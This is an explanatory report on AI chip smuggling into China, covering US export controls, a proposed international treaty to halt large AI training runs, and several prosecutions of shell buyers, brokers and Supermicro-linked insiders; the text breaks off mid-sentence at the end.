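# AI Chip Smuggling and the Black Market a Global Ban Might Face

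## What export controls forbid and what a global halt would forbid

AI chip smuggling is the illegal movement of the processors that train and run advanced AI models, usually into a country that the exporting state has barred from buying them. Most of the known traffic goes to China. The United States has banned sales of its most powerful AI chips there since October 2022, but traders have still got large numbers in, mainly by diversion, which means sending lawfully bought chips on to an unlicensed buyer or country. Estimates of the total are rough, and most of the court cases they draw on are still unproven.

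The smuggling record also bears on proposals for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, which would depend on knowing where the chips are. Some researchers want a halt because they fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for one. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Export controls and a global halt forbid quite different things, though if the US government can't keep its chips out of China, it seems doubtful that a treaty could keep them away from everybody.

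### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or data-centre GPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic inside neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It has specialised circuits for that multiplication and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies numbers fast enough to keep the circuits busy. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025.

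Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations, the first of them GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty draft. At a speed that Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, a single H100 would take about 320 years to complete a run that size, so a developer would need about 1,300 of them to finish in three months. Larger runs need many times more. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers normally put them in the same data centre and connect them with very fast links.

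Regulators need a way to compare one chip with another. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 to count both steps. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. This leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The formula multiplies by bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. On 8-bit numbers the H100 does about twice as many operations per second, each with half the bits, so its score hardly changes.

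The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) in a group of chips is their total TPP divided by 15,840. Neither TPP nor H100e measures how much memory a chip has or how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters in training but think it matters less than computing speed. The difference has mattered to Nvidia's customers in China, as the history of the American rules shows.

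### The American controls in outline

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. The first version of the rule was based on both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could move data to other chips. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on the H800.

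BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Officials had concluded that the chips still on sale allowed training very close to the cutting edge, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They dropped the connection test. The strictest tier of the new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more (about 0.3 H100e), and any with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density (roughly, TPP per square millimetre of silicon) of at least 5.92, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also required licences for exports to more countries and set a presumption of denial for China.

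Nvidia responded with the H20, a near-threshold chip, meaning one that a company designs or chooses to fall just inside what the rules allow. It had much less computing power than the H100 but kept fast memory, which suits it to running already-trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. BIS loosened the rules that August by approving the H20 for China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, and later extended this loosening to the more powerful H200. In November 2026 it tightened them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, by extending licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and also to chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

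These rules left a great deal of lawful trade in place. Until the November 2026 change, exporters needed a licence to sell to about 40 countries and to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Malaysian or Singaporean firm without a parent in China could order H100s with no licence. A seller's liability for what happened to the chips after the sale depended partly on what it knew about the end use. American officials had little power over chips already in China, where BIS has had trouble inspecting even the buyers it licensed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

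### The halt that MIRI proposes

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. Nobody has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't exist. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join, and would initially be the only members of its governing council. A technical body under the council would do the counting and inspecting.

The treaty's central prohibition would bar anyone from running a training job of more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train below 10^22 without permission. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, further training would be capped at 10^23. The technical body could make exceptions,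 for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

The rules on chips exist to make the training limits checkable. Any group of chips above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, shared a fast connection or worked on the same job. A company could therefore keep two standard eight-chip H100 servers in its office, but a third in the same building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, which is too slow, in the drafters' view, to be practical.

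Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly hidden clusters of various sizes would reach each limit, and they laid out a timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Target for monitoring clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
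| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

The treaty text would give each country 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, but the timetable allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. Honest owners would have reported theirs by day 100. Someone who had hidden 90 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about 130 days, long before the search for clusters of that size was due to end.

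To find existing chips, governments would combine compulsory reporting with manufacturers' sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews with technicians, sting operations and rewards for owners who came forward. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100e, but that finding those below 100 H100e may be quite difficult. They also want investigators to watch the black market, since they believe smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

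Inspectors would track new chips from the manufacture of the processor and its HBM through packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared facility. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making the chips. The plan depends on there being few companies that can do this work. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three firms dominate HBM. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, which would shut off an obvious source of spare parts.

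The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which that number falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, a 16-chip limit would be too generous within a few years.

AI chips would remain legal under a global halt. Companies could still buy and own them and use them to run existing models, and an individual could keep an H100 at home. Factories could still make the chips, though the governing council could cap annual output.

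### A monitored-use halt and a full chip ban

MIRI proposes a monitored-use halt, a global agreement that would ban large training runs but let existing chips run approved work under inspection. A full chip ban would be a stricter agreement that ends production of AI chips and retires existing ones.

Scher and colleagues discuss the stricter version, in which the world would dismantle its chips and the factories that make them, but they don't choose it. Its main attraction is the extra warning time. If the chips stayed in place, a government that decided to break the treaty could start training at once, perhaps in data centres that had been under inspection a week earlier. If the chips and factories were gone, it might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have that long to notice and intervene. But the world would lose everything that the chips do now. Scher and colleagues think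 monitoring is feasible, so they aren't persuaded that the extra warning time is worth that loss.

If governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling, MIRI writes, banning all new AI chips would be another approach. The smuggling record therefore bears directly on which kind of ban anyone should want. This is awkward for MIRI, because evidence that chips are easily smuggled counts against the milder ban and in favour of a ban on all new chips, which more governments would refuse.

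### Can one carry the record over?

One could infer that a global ban would produce a smaller black market than today's export controls do. On this reasoning, the controls leak because they bind one bloc while a large and willing buyer remains outside it, and a global ban would bind that buyer too. The opposite inference is about as easy to draw, since prohibition makes the banned good scarce, scarcity raises its price, and people will take greater risks for a greater reward.

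Enforcement depends heavily on who is responsible for it. The US controls are American law, so Chinese police have no duty to enforce them. A treaty would give them that duty, and they can search a warehouse in Shenzhen, which American agents can't. That helps only if Beijing wants the chips found. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to suspect each other of hiding chips. A government hiding chips on its own soil has advantages that private smugglers lack.

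Diversion begins with a lawful first sale. A full chip ban would abolish such sales, but a monitored-use halt would still allow them. For holdings of 16 H100e or less, governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when somebody was accumulating chips. Seven purchases of that size would exceed 100 chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to be left once governments have catalogued the clusters.

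A global halt would also change how much a smuggled chip is worth to different buyers. Today, a Chinese company can use a smuggled H100 for ordinary business. Under a monitored-use halt, ordinary businesses would have legal chips, so hidden chips would appeal mostly to buyers who were planning a forbidden training run or determined to avoid inspectors. There may be few such buyers, but some could be states with large budgets. Under a full chip ban, even a firm that only wanted to run an old chatbot would need an illegal chip.

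It would also take less smuggling for a global halt to fail than for export controls to fail. Export controls aim to keep China behind, and they can partly succeed even if some chips get through. Smuggling 1,000 H100s would add at most one percent to what Scher and colleagues think has already reached China. But the same 1,000 chips in one hidden building could, in twelve days, complete a training run that their proposed treaty prohibits.

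## Small traders: shell buyers in the United States and brokers in China

A small company can smuggle a thousand chips. Since August 2025, US prosecutors have announced four cases against small companies that allegedly bought AI chips in the United States for customers in China, and three of them probably handled more than a thousand chips each. The owner of one of the four, Hao Global of Houston, has pleaded guilty, so his purchases are the best documented. Most of the allegations against the other three are still unproven.

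### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global, which the US attorney in Houston called a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The U.S. Department of Justice gave that figure in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, its announcement of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

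Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a news magazine, found in the court papers that he agreed to take more than 7,000 chips. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

Hsu's first deal, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, at a total price of $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so he was paying about $22,500 per chip if the boards were full. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo knew. Lenovo describes the deal as a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied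 about his identity and paperwork. Because the sale was domestic, it needed no export licence, and the controls depended on how carefully Lenovo checked its customer's story.

In the second deal, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wanted 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu put down a deposit on a $55.6 million order, this time telling Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025, agents from BIS, the export-control office, stopped the chips in Atlanta when he tried to export them.

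Hsu then turned to a group of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small IT business, had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export paperwork allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators traced five shipments of Nvidia chips to the warehouses and believe the chips went on to Canada and then probably to China. Two loads came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu.

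The scheme ended after agents received a tip in May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips, and the traders apparently thought thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips if a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, organised the inspectors. The traders paid the ransom into an account that the government controlled, and agents were waiting when the traders arrived with three trucks.

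Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". He wants BIS to pay for such tips, and a bill in Congress would strengthen incentives to report violations.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison but had agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston.

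### ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Earthmade

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles, founded shortly after the United States began requiring licences for AI chips in October 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China over nearly three years. Court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* mention H100s. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the number of H100s at about 1,600.

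The payments to ALX are the clearest clue in the public account. Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of those companies had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million. Agents then searched the office and seized the owners' phones, where they found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to get around American law.

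Prosecutors charged Geng and Yang in August 2025. In June 2026, a federal court in the same part of California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The person sentenced may be one of the ALX defendants, but this is unconfirmed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the owners of Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, and two other men used the company as a front to buy chips and ship them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the department, the company never took part in a property deal. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the group allegedly found customers in China before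 placing the orders. One defendant owned an Alabama company with a licence to sell Nvidia's chips. If the charges are true, this seller took part in the scheme, so better checks on customers would not have stopped him.

Two Janford shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 preceded the H100 and has about a third of its computing power, so Epoch AI counts these as 126 H100e. Agents stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. When the Justice Department announced the charges in November 2025, it mentioned false paperwork, fake contracts and $3.89 million in transfers from China, but not what first led agents to the group.

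The last and largest of the four cases is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server dealer in the City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on September 29, 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he sent more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026).

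In one order detailed in the indictment, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The reason for the email isn't clear from the public account. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 H100s if each server held eight. The true number of H100s is probably lower, because the case also covers A100s and gaming cards, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026).

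Lui first appeared in court on October 1, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* reports that the three counts against him carry a combined maximum of 50 years. The charges came about two years after the last alleged shipments. Epoch AI's list of known cases, published in April 2026, doesn't include Earthmade. Rajaraman and colleagues, who are designing a chip that can prove its location, say investigators in the ALX and Earthmade cases had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

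Some of these prosecutions may still fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviewed five prosecutions that December, including Janford and the Houston case. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but didn't identify the case in which that ruling was made. It still described the Janford charges as allegations.

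### Chips ordered and chips that arrived

Headline sums often include chips that never left the United States. Hsu's case is known as a $160 million smuggling scheme, but the US attorney said agents had kept about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas. Epoch AI believes, based on the plea agreement, that 1,776 of Hsu's chips reached China, about a quarter of the number he agreed to buy.

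| Company | Ordered or shipped | Said to have reached China | Basis for the arrival claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s | 1,776 chips | Plea agreement |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate | No separate count | Shipping records, payments and phone messages |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers | 400 A100s | Indictment |
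| Earthmade | Servers worth over $300 million | All of them, as alleged | Indictment, with an email about 27 servers |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an even larger order. Prosecutors allege that three people used the name of a Thai company in October 2023 to order 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million. This order is even weaker evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because it shows only what the buyers intended, and a total that included it would count chips that may not have been smuggled.

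The firmest figure in these cases is 1,776 chips, plus a few hundred H100e for which prosecutors have described specific shipments. These quantities are tiny next to the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro indictment. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need, though they could serve research institutes or military users.

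### The resale market in China

Chips that reach China usually go to brokers and distributors, who resell them there despite the US export ban. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them, according to Epoch AI. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

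Those counts are of people who offered chips, and some of them may not have had any. Several brokers could also have been offering the same stock, and the two newspapers probably found many of the same sellers. But reporters have seen sale contracts and photographs of restricted chips in China, so the trade is real.

Epoch AI has collected details of individual deals. The smallest involved a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60 A100s. Three brokers handled far more:

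| Broker | H100-equivalents | Value at manufacturer's price | Resale value | Resale price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | About $50 million | $103 million | About $51,500 |
| "William" | 2,400 | Not given | $120 million | $50,000 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | About $47,900 |

Zhou's and Mike's chips resold at similar prices, but Zhou's sold for about twice the manufacturer's price and Mike's for only 1.3 times. Nearly all the difference comes from the starting price, which works out to $25,000 per chip for Zhou and $37,500 for Mike. Perhaps one deal was for bare boards and the other for complete servers. Hsu's boards cost about $22,500 per chip and Earthmade's servers about $35,000, again assuming eight chips in each. Epoch AI estimates that chips generally resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That margin has to pay everyone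 along the route, from the shell buyer to the last broker. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so buyers also get less for their money.

William's order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless includes the deal in its list of diversions.

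### Why the brokers can advertise

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, because the controls are American and China has no matching ban on sales. A broker who helped arrange the export could face American charges, but he has little reason to fear arrest while he stays in China. A shopkeeper who buys from an importer and sells to a local company runs even less risk.

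Most of the legal danger falls on the people who get the chips out of the United States or through a transit country, so a dealer in Shenzhen doesn't need to charge much for the risk of prison. He can also advertise, and a customer who thinks his price is too high can try dozens of competitors. These conditions probably keep prices down. The markup of 1.5 to 2 times therefore reflects the risk of breaking US law, and may be a poor guide to what chips would cost if China enforced its own ban.

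Advertising also lets journalists see the trade, because a reporter can find a broker and ask the same questions as a customer. A company that arranges its own imports has no reason to advertise, so journalists are much less likely to hear of it. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips go through middlemen, partly because every diversion it knows of did. But the known cases would show the same pattern if investigators were bad at finding private deals.

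A treaty like MIRI's would make orders of 200 or 300 H100s for an undeclared site illegal, and the brokers who took them would presumably stop advertising. Enforcers would then lose those advertisements, which are one of the best sources on today's smuggling. Sales below the treaty's 16-chip threshold could continue openly.

### Purchases by Chinese universities

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often a small part of the contract, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

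Only one of the four purchases described in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is a completed award that lists a restricted AI chip, so the examples are weaker evidence than the total might suggest. In that purchase, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. The listing for Peking University's health centre includes restricted networking equipment, and the one for Minzu University includes only a facial recognition server.

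Even a completed contract doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s in China until October 2022 and A800s for about a year after that, so some of these may be old stock. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, over about six months, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its separate search of trade data found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 per shipment, which is roughly what Earthmade allegedly paid for one H100 server.

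## Insiders and a pass-through company: the Supermicro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China on a far larger scale than any of the small traders. The orders totaled about $2.5 billion, roughly eight times the value of the servers in the Earthmade case. All of them went to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a company in San Jose, California, that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One of the accused co-founded the company, another worked in its Taiwan office, and the third was a contractor. The contractor has pleaded guilty, and the charges against the other two are unproven.

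### Orders on behalf of hidden buyers

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993. When agents arrested him, he sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors describe Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as general manager of the Taiwan office, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager there. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

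The alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The two men allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia which servers to order, and the executives ordered them as if for the company's own use. This firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, was a pass-through company, meaning one that places orders for a hidden buyer.

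Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s. Epoch AI counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100 equivalents.

The Justice Department didn't name Company-1 or any Chinese customer. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them.

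Someone who orders this many servers has to convince the seller's compliance staff, which is difficult for an outsider. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order 500 more, and that deal also failed.

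Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 too. As its orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

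David Rybicki, who co-leads the white-collar defence practice at the law firm K&L Gates, told Fortune (2026) that the compliance department had apparently failed to detect the scheme. That may be a little harsh, because if the allegations are true, the staff noticed something was wrong but were trying to stop orders that a co-founder of their company wanted to go through.

### Why prosecutors give two figures

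Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, counting only those assembled in the United States and diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion figure often used to describe the smuggling case is the price of everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction.

The smaller figure therefore covers about three weeks of a two-year scheme. Those weeks were exceptional, since Company-1 bought only about $100 million of servers in an average month. At the three-week rate, the two-year total would be almost $18 billion, seven times what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say the scheme became more brazen over time, which is consistent with a surge near the end.

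That leaves about $2 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many, and that "most of the servers" it ordered went to China through brokers, according to the indictment as quoted by Epoch AI. If "most" means more than half by value, at least another $740 million worth went to China on dates that aren't in the Justice Department's announcement. Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in its model.

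Some of the other servers were apparently assembled outside the United States. That may matter to a prosecutor, because the charges concern American-assembled machines, but it doesn't affect how much computing power China gained.

The number of diverted servers is also unclear. The Justice Department's announcement quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers", but *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, has "significant quantities" in his statement instead. Hundreds is probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers, or $250,000 per server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers, or fewer if the shipments were mainly newer, more expensive models.

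### The warehouse inspections

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the warehouse held non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all. The indictment alleges that one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia at the time, EconoTimes reports.

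Assuming the same rough price of $250,000 each, the 2,107 servers would have been only about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years, even if all of them had been real. The rest could have been at other sites or not yet delivered, but an auditor with the complete sales records could have asked to see them.

The US Commerce Department made its own visit in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that exported goods are where the buyer claims. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared the warehouse beforehand, using some of the dummies from August and putting serial-number stickers on them. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work on December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at Company-1's law firm and answered the officials' questions.

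In both inspections, the servers were in storage, where there was little to check except boxes and labels. A serial number identifies a server only if the sticker is on the right machine. Inspectors could have learned much more by switching on a few servers chosen at random. It was also suspicious that the servers were in storage, because a company that had really spent so much on AI servers would presumably want to run them.

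MIRI's draft treaty would put chips in declared facilities under continuing monitoring, so anyone using dummies would have to make them pass for working machines over a long period. That should be much harder than preparing a warehouse for one visit. The alleged "friendly" auditor is a more serious worry, since such monitoring also depends on honest inspectors. Governments would at least need to make sure that companies had no say in who inspected them.

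### The state of the prosecution

Liaw and Sun both initially pleaded not guilty before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Under his agreement, which EconoTimes dates to November 12, he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027.

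Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang knew. Public reports of the plea don't give the number of servers Sun admitted diverting. Liaw still denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His trial was due to start on November 2, 2026, but by December 1 his next court date was May 3, 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains a fugitive. The most serious charge against each man carries up to 20 years in prison.

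Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro or Nvidia. Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its rules, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the three men deceived the company, which has cut ties with them. In August 2026, after an independent review, Supermicro said that its current senior management hadn't known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left.

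Supermicro also received the money from the sales, whatever its managers knew. Shareholders have sued it, alleging that it concealed how much it depended on illicit sales to China. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, sent it a subpoena in April 2026, its second in about two years.

### Charges in Taiwan

In a separate Taiwanese case, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people on August 24, 2026, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The defendants include Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan operation, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors call the "central figure". This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

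The Keelung case involves 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and prosecutors allege that 74 of them entered China. If each server held eight chips, those 74 held 592 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100e, assuming a B300 counts for about as much as a B200. Hao Global got a similar amount of computing power to China. An insider at Nvidia could presumably do much more damage than the owner of a shell company, but the quantity alleged in this case was modest.

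Taiwanese investigators also searched Supermicro offices and the homes of six people before the indictment, according to Tom's Hardware. Supermicro denies that investigators raided its premises and says it voluntarily gave them access to employees' computers. It later dismissed several employees after its own investigation.

These searches and charges matter because much of the trade passes through Taiwan. Many of Nvidia's chips and servers are made there, and the servers for Company-1 went through Supermicro's Taiwanese site. American agents have no power to search homes or arrest Chang in Taiwan, but the Keelung prosecutors can do both if Taiwanese law gives them grounds. A global treaty would require this kind of local enforcement from every member, and Taiwan has shown that a government can do it without one.

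Gerut reports that Congress also gave BIS an extra $44 million to combat illicit technology exports and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which would double the export control workforce.

The licensing rule of November 2026 may do more to prevent another Company-1, because a similar order from a Southeast Asian company would now probably need a licence. BIS officials would then decide whether the buyer could use the servers. False leases might deceive them too, but a Supermicro executive couldn't lift a government hold.

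### How far a few large cases determine the total

The 12 known cases on Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for half of that, if all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres, accounts for another 111,000. The other ten cases, which include Hao Global and the brokers in China, add up to about 28,000.

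Since the Supermicro total is uncertain, it helps to repeat the comparison with lower values:

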